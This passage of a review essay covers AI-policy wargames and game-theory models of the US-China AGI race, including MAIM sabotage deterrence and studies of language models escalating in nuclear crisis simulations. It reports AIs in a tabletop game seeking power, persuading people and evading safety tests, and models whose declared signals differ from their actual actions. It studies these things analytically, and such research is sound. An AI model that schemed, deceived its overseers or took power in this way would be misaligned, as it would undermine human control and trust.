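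If officials and analysts had reacted differently to the same scenario, RAND could have learned how much its results depend on who plays. Smith and colleagues report whether a topic came up in one, two or all four runs, which is more precise than the "most games" of the Intelligence Rising study. But they don't identify the runs or count how many players favoured each response. They also made small changes to the scenario between runs. Attribution came up in every run, so that result at least doesn't depend on the mix of players.

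Senior officials took part throughout the European exercises, but all the participants played the same side. Nobody played the developer of FlowGPT threatening to move to another country, or an ally refusing to share intelligence. The American exercises leave out the same kinds of roles, so when the players recommend a partnership with AI companies, nobody is there to state the companies' terms.

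The players also don't have to choose among the things they ask for. Robot Insurgency alone lists seven main capabilities and five playbooks, from backup systems for finance, food and health care to rules of engagement for a hostile AI. Each is reasonable on its own, but a government can't build all of them at once. Government teams in Intelligence Rising had to choose because they had only two actions a turn. RAND could give its players ten points to divide among the items on their list, which would show what they consider most urgent and whether officials and analysts have the same priorities.

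Smith and colleagues list gifts to RAND from donors including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and the investor Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have also paid for work on the risks of advanced AI. RAND says its donors don't influence its findings. The funding doesn't make the players' requests less sincere, but it is a reason to pay attention to which crises the series includes. A scenario in which a government spends billions preparing for AGI that then doesn't arrive would test a different kind of mistake.

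The main limitation is that a player's wish for a capability isn't evidence that it would work. In Bartels's terms, these exercises explore a system rather than evaluate a solution. The players who wanted to trace the cyberattack quickly never got to use a tracing team, so they couldn't discover whether its answer would come too late or whether half the committee would refuse to believe it. In Crimson Contagion, staff from two agencies tried to exchange data and found that their computers were incompatible, whereas RAND's players could only say that agencies ought to cooperate.

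Smith and colleagues plan more runs of Robot Insurgency, in which players may be able to attribute the attack quickly or may start with better-protected infrastructure. Other groups may criticise finished playbooks instead of asking for new ones. If players who know the attacker's identity still can't agree on a response, faster attribution is less useful than the first four groups believed. The control team would still decide how well the new capability works, and it should sometimes let the tracing team accuse the wrong country.

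## Games about attack, escalation and agreement between the United States and China

Players in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise could recommend sabotaging a Chinese AI system without any Chinese team retaliating. Real leaders in either country would have to deal with the other's response, so several research groups have built games and mathematical models of what two rival governments might do to each other.

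RAND's game Breakwater deals with preventive attacks. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026), RAND's overview of the game, describes the danger that the United States or China might use military force, cyberattacks or other means beyond normal peacetime statecraft against parts of the other's AI industry. The attacker might want to secure its own lead or stop its rival from reaching AGI first. The designers want to know under what conditions a competitor would attack, how its beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks it accepts, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND had only begun to play the game when it published the overview, so the findings are "initial observations and hypotheses".

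In Intelligence Rising, the side that was behind sometimes attacked, and Axios reports that its designers have become more concerned about this over time. But the rules also made attacking attractive. Knowing when racing and attacking would make sense in theory makes it easier to judge how much the rules contributed to an attack.

### When racing pays

RAND has published two models of the race. The simpler one, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models a single choice by two countries. Without knowing the other's choice, each picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risks. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff A. The other receives a smaller payoff B, since it can still adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being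 first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents shared dangers such as an AI that escapes control, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming first is worth 100 points and coming second is worth 20. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a 20 percent chance of coming first, and the shared loss is 10 points. Each cell of the table lists the American payoff first.

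| Shared cost 10 | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| United States: baseline | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| United States: accelerated | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

If only the United States accelerates, it has an 80 percent chance of 100 points and a 20 percent chance of 20. Its expected score is 84, or 74 after subtracting the 10 points that both countries lose. Accelerating is better for the United States whether China holds back (74 against 60) or accelerates too (50 against 26), and the same is true for China. So both accelerate and get 50 points each, when they could have had 60 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the two AI companies in the opening section face it too.

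Now raise the shared cost to 30 and leave everything else alone.

| Shared cost 30 | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| United States: baseline | 60, 60 | 6, 54 |
| United States: accelerated | 54, 6 | 30, 30 |

The United States now does better by holding back if China holds back (60 against 54), but it still does better by accelerating if China accelerates (30 against 6). This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and both countries prefer the one in which neither races. In general, racing is the better choice regardless of what the rival does if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than the shared cost, c. With these numbers, (0.5 − x)(A − B) is 0.3 × 80, or 24, so the dilemma disappears once c rises above 24.

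The race may continue because each country has to guess what the other will do. At a shared loss of 30, the United States should hold back only if it puts the chance that China will also hold back above 80 percent (24 divided by 30). At a loss of 120, a 20 percent chance would be enough. Fear of catastrophe therefore reduces the trust an agreement needs, and inspections can provide some of the trust still required. Abraham and colleagues, who don't use these figures, similarly argue that both countries need ways to verify each other's commitments, since in every version of their model a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too.

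The game assumes that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. This matters a lot, because a country that is certain its rival is racing then can't reduce the danger by holding back, even if c is enormous. Abraham and colleagues list a different cost structure as a possible extension. If the second racer added another 30 points of danger, two racing countries would get 0 each, while a country that held back against a racing rival would still get 6. Holding back would then be better whatever the rival did. Whether a second reckless programme adds much danger to the first is a technical question about AI that neither diplomats nor game players can settle.

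#### Choosing again every year

AGI may take years to arrive, and governments can revise their decisions in the meantime. In the second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until one of them reaches AGI, and meanwhile they earn returns from ordinary AI progress. They can also agree to hold back, under the threat that both will race from then on if either breaks the agreement.

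This example keeps the first table, with its shared cost of 10, and adds invented returns for each round that passes without AGI: 5 points each if both countries hold back, 3 each if both race, and 6 for a country that races alone. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, keeping the agreement is worth 105 points to each country and breaking it about 82. If the chance is 50 percent, keeping it is worth 65 and breaking it 66.5. The same two governments could therefore keep a treaty while AGI seemed far off and break it when AGI seemed close, without either becoming more aggressive.

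Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, is gloomier. In his model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons" that come with an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its makers intended.

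The two RAND papers thus reach different conclusions about repetition, which can help in the first model but does harm in Root's. A likely reason is that the threat of punishment restrains a country only if its victim will still be able to retaliate, which a wonder weapon could prevent. The countries' options also differ, since they can only speed up in the first model but can damage each other in Root's.

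Building a weapon and using it can be different games as well. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with nuclear arms. If a country loses 1 point by building them but can then take 2 points from an unarmed rival, both countries build and each ends up 1 point worse off, which is a prisoner's dilemma. But once both have the weapons and can destroy each other, neither wants to fire if the other won't, so the decision to fire is a coordination game. Two governments could likewise be unable to stop an AI race and still have good reasons not to attack each other.

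### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack to stop the most dangerous part of the race, the attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Suppose China is about to build one. Americans would be in danger if China lost control of it, and also if China kept control, because their rival would then have an overwhelming advantage. Washington would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and Beijing would do the same to an American project. Since both governments know this, neither would try to gain dominance by building a superintelligence.

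Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a model's training to physically damaging data centres. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also mentions strikes on the energy supply.

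In the race model's terms, MAIM would lower the payoff for accelerating alone. In the first table, a country gains 14 points by accelerating while its rival holds back (74 instead of 60). If sabotage would take 40 points from the accelerating country, a 35 percent chance of sabotage would cancel the gain.

But this assumes that the saboteur never attacks a country that is holding back. Suppose intelligence agencies catch a racing country 60 percent of the time and wrongly accuse a restrained one 30 percent of the time. Racing is then worth 50 points and holding back 48, so racing is still the better choice, even though the racer usually suffers an attack. To deter racing in this game, the difference between the two rates has to exceed 35 percentage points. A false accusation weakens deterrence as much as a missed race does, because a country that expects to be attacked either way might as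 well race.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on nations observing each other's progress, and that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but the images don't show what the machines inside are learning.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr raises several other objections. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. There is also no obvious threshold for when to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use it to block the attack, which might encourage it to hurry. And both sides would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", ready to start a war over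 ambiguous signs.

He also thinks the Cold War comparison is backwards. Nuclear peace depended on weapons that would survive a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on first strikes that work and on both sides staying ready to carry them out.

The objection about hundreds of targets applies more strongly to missile strikes than to spying, because an insider at one laboratory might ruin a training run without damaging anything else. But a government could repeat the run within months, so covert sabotage would have to continue for years without anyone discovering who was behind it. If the victim never found out, the sabotage would delay the project without deterring anyone.

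Iskander Rehman and other RAND researchers earlier criticised MAIM's threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and sabotage only preserves a balance of power. That may be a fair answer about who would be to blame, but deterrence depends on how the target understands the attack. Chinese leaders who believed they were building a commercial product would hardly see missiles on their data centres as self-defence.

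Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, starts with both countries publicly promising not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep up in AI development and, above all, make its data centres and the rest of society harder to damage. This is close to the strategy of Frelinger and Mueller, which aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

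The plan fits Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives one country total power. If he is right, no country will have a good moment to attack. He concedes that leaders might lash out if a clear threshold appeared, or if they believed there was one. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, players who believed in a lasting lead did argue for more aggressive action.

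There is also a tension within his plan. He suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry so that no attack could destroy it, but inspectors couldn't find hidden data centres either, which could make an agreement to slow down harder to verify.

### When players don't know what the rival's AI can do

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, has tested how this kind of uncertainty affects decisions. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises held in early 2023 with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. The exercises were about AI that helps armed forces and governments process information, not a race to build AGI. CSIS used fictional countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of China. All the players represented Green State, a nuclear power with a treaty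 to defend Orange State. Purple State, also a nuclear power, was disputing territory at sea with Orange State.

CSIS randomly assigned the players to two rooms and gave them the same briefing, except that one room received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and the other was told only that such capabilities existed. Nobody played Purple. Unknown to the players, its moves followed a script that escalated in every round, whatever they did. Designers call such a game "1.5-sided".

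In the first round, players picked three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Before the second round, Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at bases in Orange, and the dead included four Green military advisers. Before the third, Purple struck early-warning radars and bomber bases in Green itself and threatened to use nuclear weapons. In these later rounds, players chose a military response and decided which part of Purple's "battle network" to hit: its sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons.

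On most measures, CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the rooms. The players chose similar mixtures of diplomacy and force, of similar average severity, and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. The exception was the military response in the third round, when players who knew about Purple's AI ordered limited strikes and players who didn't know about it ordered heavier ones, though still without nuclear weapons. The second group called this "escalating to de-escalate" and hoped a stronger blow would make up for what they didn't know.

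The first round supports the same conclusion. Players who knew Purple's capabilities chose the mildest kind of signal ten times because they expected Purple's systems to notice it, while players who didn't know chose it four times. Those who didn't know chose moderate pressure more often (60 percent of their choices, compared with 36 percent for the informed players), partly to test how Purple would react.

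A sample of 29 players is too small to establish CSIS's conclusion that AI "does not pose risks on its own". With about 15 people in each group, only a very large difference, such as 30 percent against 80 percent, would show up reliably. The one positive result could be due to chance. If knowledge of Purple's AI made no difference, and CSIS made six independent comparisons, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one looked significant. Players in the same room also discussed the crisis together, so their choices weren't independent. CSIS calls for more observations and more players from outside the United States.

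The players' reasons are more informative than the averages. Players who knew about Purple's AI wanted to slow the crisis by confusing the software that advised Purple's leaders. But they worried about hitting the data-processing centres, which are often next to power and telecommunications equipment that civilians need. An attack there could look like an attack on the population. Physical attacks under MAIM would target much the same kind of site. Some players in the other room thought it dangerous to cut Purple's communications, because its software would keep giving advice based on old data.

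Players in both rooms also wanted more reconnaissance, and knowingly accepted the risk that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake the extra aircraft and sensors for preparations for war. A government trying to discover whether its rival was secretly racing would face the same problem. The players had identified a possible source of error, whereas an analyst can simply put a probability of error into a race model, as in the example with the false accusations. Because Purple followed a script, nobody on its side had to interpret Green's aircraft. The game therefore shows which misunderstandings Americans fear, but not how often they would happen.

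### Who asks for a pause

Diplomacy couldn't succeed in the CSIS game because the script made Purple escalate regardless. Players can bargain more freely in the tabletop exercise of the AI Futures Project, an American group that forecasts AI development. They represent governments, AI companies, AI safety researchers and others. One player controls the AI systems and draws their goals from a set that includes goals the systems' developers would approve of, goals they wouldn't, and mixtures of the two.

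The exercise has several versions. In "Plan A", the American government is much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the designers expect the real one to be, and it leads an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government is the more worried and competent one, and it considers human extinction and American dominance in AI equally unacceptable. The companies and other governments behave roughly as the players expect the real ones would.

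A participant who played one run each of Plan A and Optimal China recalls that the humans won easily in Plan A, because they managed to pause, while the AIs won easily in Optimal China. According to the participant, China had much less leverage than the United States to push for a treaty, because it had less computing power and less influence abroad. Even in Plan A, China couldn't persuade an economic partner such as Brazil to support its counterproposal to the American deal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States.

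An example with invented numbers shows why it mattered who proposed the pause. Suppose the American government is sure to win the race and values winning at 100 points, but there is a 30 percent chance that the AI then takes over and leaves the government with nothing. Racing is worth 70 points, so a treaty worth 75 is attractive. If American leaders think the chance of a takeover is only 2 percent, racing is worth 98 and China can offer almost nothing better. China, which expects to lose the race, would accept nearly any treaty that gave it a share of the benefits. The leading country could therefore get a pause by asking for one, but the trailing country first had to convince its rival of the danger.

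In the Optimal China run, this would have been difficult even with time and goodwill. The AI wanted power but had some ethical limits. The American companies tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI avoided, so the safety tests gave American leaders no reason to raise their estimate of the risk.

Two runs can suggest this explanation but can't confirm it. The players and their tactics may have mattered as much as the roles. An organiser thought China could have pushed for a deal earlier and more boldly, and wanted to try that version again. That run also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. In the repeated race model, breaking a treaty is also most tempting during this period. Because the designers told one government to want a pause, neither run is evidence of how likely a real government is to want one.

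The game also included AIs in the bargaining, which the race models don't. The AIs could persuade people, and they used conflicts between the humans to advance their own goals. Past a certain level of capability, every important player needed AI advisers, so the AIs had influence on all sides. In the RAND models a catastrophe is a harm that the countries suffer, whereas in this game the AIs were working towards one. The participant wasn't sure that real AI systems would be as persuasive, and the AIs may well have seemed so because a persuasive human was playing them.

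At one point in the game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, more important. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 3 a month. If missiles destroy 80 units, a month of Taiwanese production rises from 3 percent of the total to 15 percent. In this game, sabotage gave the rivals a new reason to fight over Taiwan, although MAIM's supporters want it to restore a balance between them.

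### What happens inside each country

Both RAND models treat a country as one player with one set of payoffs. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) introduces a broader game, in which players face the decisions of national leaders who are developing AGI and bringing it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. RAND designed Tsunami to explore how this would affect relations between states, and the paper covers lessons about how nations are likely to behave and how to design such games.

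A country that builds AGI first may gain little if it can't integrate the technology into its society. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model combines development and adoption. They cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models while China puts more effort into spreading existing ones through its economy.

Suppose strikes, lawsuits and public distrust halved the value of coming first in both countries, from 100 points to 50, while coming second was still worth 20. The left-hand side of the racing condition would fall from 24 to 9, below the shared cost of 10 in the first table, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game. Domestic opposition to AI could therefore make an international agreement easier, but only if it affected both countries.

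A country may also contain several players with different aims. In the AI Futures run, a power struggle broke out at an American AI company, and the outcome came to depend partly on who physically controlled the computers and wrote the AI's standing instructions. A treaty between presidents would have meant little if neither of them controlled the computers and the instructions. A company can become a separate player during a game if the person in that role stops obeying, whereas a modeler has to decide beforehand to treat it as one.

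### Payoffs that play can't supply

A game can show that players attack when they expect to lose, but not how bad losing would be. That depends on what AGI can do and how quickly others can copy it, and the designers have to decide both when they write the scenario. The race model has the same limitation because its four main quantities are all unknown.

Some scholars think being first to artificial general intelligence would bring a smaller military advantage than most players assume. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, an international affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that first-mover advantages in war are uncertain and easy to overstate. Armed forces adapt to what their enemies do, and even a perfect artificial intelligence would meet many of the obstacles that make quick victories over a great power rare. If policymakers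 agreed, they would have less reason to race in secret or to attack first.

The shared cost, c, is just as disputed. Abraham and colleagues assume that speed adds danger. But in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments can easily miscalculate. Faster development could shorten that period. Another paper in the collection is titled "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster". If speed made the world safer on balance, c would be negative and both countries ought to accelerate, but Abraham and colleagues consider this implausible. Running the game more times could not settle the dispute, because the control team would have to decide in advance how dangerous speed was.

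Games can, however, measure what players believe the payoffs are, and governments will act on such beliefs. Before each run of a game like Breakwater, the control team could ask players to write down what first and second place are worth, how likely a cautious country is to win, and how much danger a race adds. It could then check whether the players who attacked were those whose own numbers favoured attacking. With the figures from the first table, a player who thought second place was worth 70 points instead of 20 would have no reason to race against a rival who was holding back. If such players raced anyway, distrust, the rules or the mood in the room would have to explain it. American players, though, can only guess what Chinese officials would write down.

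## Language models as players and referees

In RAND's Cyber Surprise and the CSIS exercise, a script took the place of the opposing government. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, could play that government instead. It can read the briefing, write out reasons and choose a move. An essay in War on the Rocks estimates that models can play hundreds of games in hours, while people would need months for a few dozen. Designers can also rerun a scenario with an identical player and one detail changed, which is impossible with people because they remember the last game.

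Governments may also come to rely on language models for advice. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) recounts how the Pentagon tested several of them in 2023. A war game is a safe way to find out how a model handles a crisis. The model needs to behave like a person if designers use it as a cheap substitute for officials, but not if the model itself is the subject of the study.

### Two studies from 2024

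Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models in games that began with a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. In each game, copies of one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a full nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict. The nations often built up arms against each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the most violent. This version of GPT-4 had not received the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

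That study had no human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. People and models made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. The models were also bad at playing particular people. Describing team members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did.

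Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. But later studies have adopted their basic design, in which models choose from a list of actions and researchers score how far they escalate.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns.

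The two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and a cautious young president. Beta has 347 warheads, a much larger army and an unpredictable leader. They clash in seven scenarios over matters such as mineral deposits, the confidence of allies and the survival of a regime. Three scenarios have no deadline, and the other four end after 12 to 20 turns.

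Each turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next action. It then chooses a public signal of its intended action and the action it will actually take, which may differ from the signal. Both sides move at the same time.

The menu has 30 actions, adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the American strategist Herman Kahn. Eight are concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their starting positions. Eleven use diplomacy, sanctions or conventional force. The other ten involve nuclear weapons, from an announcement that their use is "under consideration" to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The computer gives each action a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models receive only the descriptions. Nuclear actions also carry a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that moves them one to three steps up the ladder. The opponent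 is shown the result but not told that it was an accident.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike. In 16 games, at least one side threatened the other's cities or went further. In the remaining game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

The three models behaved quite differently. The last three columns of the table cover each model's 12 games against the other models and both sides of its game against itself.

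| Model | Wins and losses, no deadline | Wins and losses, deadline | Tactical strike or higher | Threat to cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1, deliberate |

Claude often threatened cities but never launched an all-out attack. Its signals were mostly accurate when little was at stake, but 70 percent of its actions in the middle of the escalation ladder were more aggressive than it had announced. Gemini was the hardest to predict, and its actions matched its signals only half the time.

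GPT-5.2 changed the most when a game had a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that opponents came to ignore its threats, but it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. In one game about regime survival, it announced on turn 17 that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but ordered only a conventional assault. Gemini then predicted an all-out conventional effort for turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into an attack on cities.

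In Payne's games, nuclear weapons rarely made an opponent back down. Payne counts 28 occasions in the appendix when a model crossed the tactical threshold and the game continued. The opponent de-escalated after four of them (14 percent), though the main text gives the figure as 18 percent.

### What the rules rewarded

No model ever chose a concession, even when it was losing. Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The scoring makes it less puzzling. Each turn, the side whose action has the higher hidden value gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two values, and a lead of five points wins the game. A model that concedes while its opponent attacks therefore loses territory. Nuclear strikes also wear down both sides' forces, but neither side loses points for civilian deaths.

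One rule favours using a nuclear weapon. A threat against cities is worth 850 on the hidden scale, but the computer counts it as 350 until one side has carried out a nuclear strike. If the opponent tests a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, which is worth 250, the threat leads by 100 points before any nuclear strike and by 600 after one, so it gains about six times as much territory after a strike. Payne added the rule to make empty threats less effective, which is reasonable, but it also means a model has to use nuclear weapons, or wait for its opponent to do so, before its largest threats count in full.

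The figure of 95 percent may also overstate nuclear use, because Payne's category of tactical use covers everything from 450 upwards, including two options that only threaten a strategic strike. On three occasions, a state made such a threat although nobody had used a nuclear weapon. If these occurred in three separate games that ended without a strike, the number of games with actual nuclear use would fall from 20 to 17, which is still a large majority.

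The briefings also encouraged escalation. One tells the leader that his allies will defect if he backs down. Another says that failing to strike first "means certain destruction", and in that scenario Gemini launched its all-out attack on the fourth turn. Claude, given the same warning, noted that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. Every model played under the same rules, so the differences between models are the tournament's best-supported result.

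The effect of deadlines is less certain. The scenarios with a deadline also had different stories, some of them about national survival, so GPT-5.2 may have responded more to the story than to the deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. He could separate them by running each scenario with and without a deadline.

No people played the game either. American officials mostly avoided using nuclear weapons in the Cold War games that Pauly studied, but those games did not award territory for escalating.

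### Training text or goals

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the escalation to the models' training text. Language models learn from published text, and the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Governments also overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those doubts. Strategists have written relatively little about how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists write more about both, partly so that future models can learn from it.

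This explanation is plausible, and the models' reasoning often reads like a strategy textbook. But it can't be complete, because GPT-5.2 was passive in some games and ruthless in others even though it had learned from the same text in all of them.

Later training probably matters too. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. Raters tend to reward peaceful language, so the model may escalate only under strong pressure. Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis as an account of how this training produces escalation, which is nearly the opposite. The violence of GPT-4-Base in the 2024 study fits Payne's version, although a model without such training is also worse at following a game's instructions. Payne can't test the idea because OpenAI doesn't publish its training details.

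The later essay in War on the Rocks suggests that escalation depends on the goals a game sets rather than on the model's disposition. Its authors had AI players represent Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. At first the players set their own goals, and they avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. The authors then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When the authors told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

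They concede that a few runs of each version can't settle the matter. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once. It set no goals at first, and players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. When a third of the options on a menu are nuclear, players may infer that nuclear weapons are a normal choice. And if Red kept its new weapons in the third version, the goal may have this effect only when combined with them.

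The two essays also disagree about what such games are for. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models, and that war games should study human decisions. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, suggest what an opponent might do, and sort through the notes afterwards. The later essay accepts these uses but argues that games between machines should count as war games too, because future decisions may come from people and AI working together. NATO's definition, which requires people to make the decisions, would exclude both Payne's tournament and the game about the border dispute.

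### Two exercises at George Mason University

George Mason University in Virginia has run two exercises in which a language model played against people, and the model was cautious in both. The first, in December 2023, used a version of a scenario that Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author of both 2024 studies, had developed at Stanford. In the scenario, an American destroyer breaks down near the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese ships surround it and stop others from helping.

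Nine people played the deputies who prepare decisions for the US president. GPT-4, without special training, separately played the same nine roles and made recommendations for the group. Staff of the university's National Security Institute played China and responded to each team separately over three turns.

The human team authorised lethal force if nothing else would get help to the destroyer. It later ordered cyberattacks on Chinese forces, imposed sweeping sanctions and began to escort merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 allowed force only in self-defence and relied on diplomacy. It also recommended plans for evacuation and for countering propaganda, which the human players hadn't considered. The players said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas if their staff had suggested them. But GPT-4 left some questions unanswered, and the organisers didn't repeat them.

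At the end, China backed down against the human team, but against GPT-4 it seized Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups that Taiwan governs, and prepared to invade Taiwan itself. Jaffer and Jones think the AI's caution encouraged the attack. They may be right, but this happened in one game, with Americans playing China. These players also heard some of the human team's discussions, so they knew more about its resolve than about GPT-4's. Other players might have answered the human team's threats with force.

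*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on the second exercise, held in November 2025. ChatGPT 4.0, an older model than those in Payne's tournament, played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. In the scenario, Russia has anchored a drilling platform under military escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago. The five turns covered about 24 hours.

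When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged film footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The attachés disagreed about whether to keep up the pressure or hold back, much as real allies might.

Experts on Russia found many of these moves realistic but considered the model too logical. It never made a nuclear threat or took a wild risk in the hope that NATO would back down. This was partly because the organisers' instructions rewarded caution. The instructions gave weights to Russian institutions and subtracted points for escalation, based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The organisers also told the model little about President Putin's personality, so it acted more like a government department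 than a regime.

The organisers wanted to know whether a model could pass for a Russian opponent, and the experts' judgement is evidence on that. Their judgement can't show that the model would predict Russia's decisions, because they can only compare its moves with what Russia has done before.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The results so far seem to follow what the designers rewarded or asked for.

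| Game | What the models were to aim for | Choice of moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Territory, which goes to the side that escalates more | Menu of 30 | Nuclear use in nearly every game |
| War on the Rocks, first two versions | Goals the players set themselves | Free | No war |
| War on the Rocks, third version | For Red, settling the dispute on its own terms | Free | Nuclear use |
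| Jaffer and Jones | A ranking of seven goals, including a peaceful solution | Free recommendations and a list | Mostly defence and diplomacy |
| Wolfe | Russian priorities, with a penalty for escalation | Free | Pressure short of war |

This pattern supports the explanation based on goals, but the games also used different models, scenarios and opponents. A proper test would keep the scenario fixed and vary only the suspected causes.

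Researchers could start with three copies of an open-weight model. They would train one further on crises that ended in compromise, another on the same amount of writing about threats and resolve, and the third on unrelated text. Each copy would play with and without the instruction to settle the dispute on its own terms, and would choose its moves either freely or from a menu. Playing 50 games with each of the 12 combinations would produce 600 games and, if they were as long as Payne's, about 22 million words of reasoning. People couldn't play that many games, but computers could do it fairly cheaply.

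If only the goal matters, all three copies might use nuclear weapons in 5 percent of games without the instruction and 80 percent with it. If the training text matters, the copies should differ even when they have the same goal. For example, the copy trained on compromises might use nuclear weapons in 30 percent of games, and the one trained on threats in 80 percent. The text might also matter only when a model has something to win, and then both essays would be partly right. The menu could have its own effect, which would appear as a difference between games with the same text and goal but different menus.

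A few runs can't distinguish these cases. If a model uses nuclear weapons in half of all games, there is a one in eight chance that three runs contain none. More runs solve this problem, but they don't remove a bias that affects every game the model plays. The experiment would therefore need models from several developers, and some human teams playing the same game. Without the human teams, researchers might learn why models escalate but not whether they do so more than people.

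### Models as referees

Language models can also decide what players' moves achieve. In the 2024 study of eight nations, a separate model described the consequences of each day's actions. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), an October preprint that has not been peer reviewed, measures how much a game's outcome depends on the method such a referee uses.

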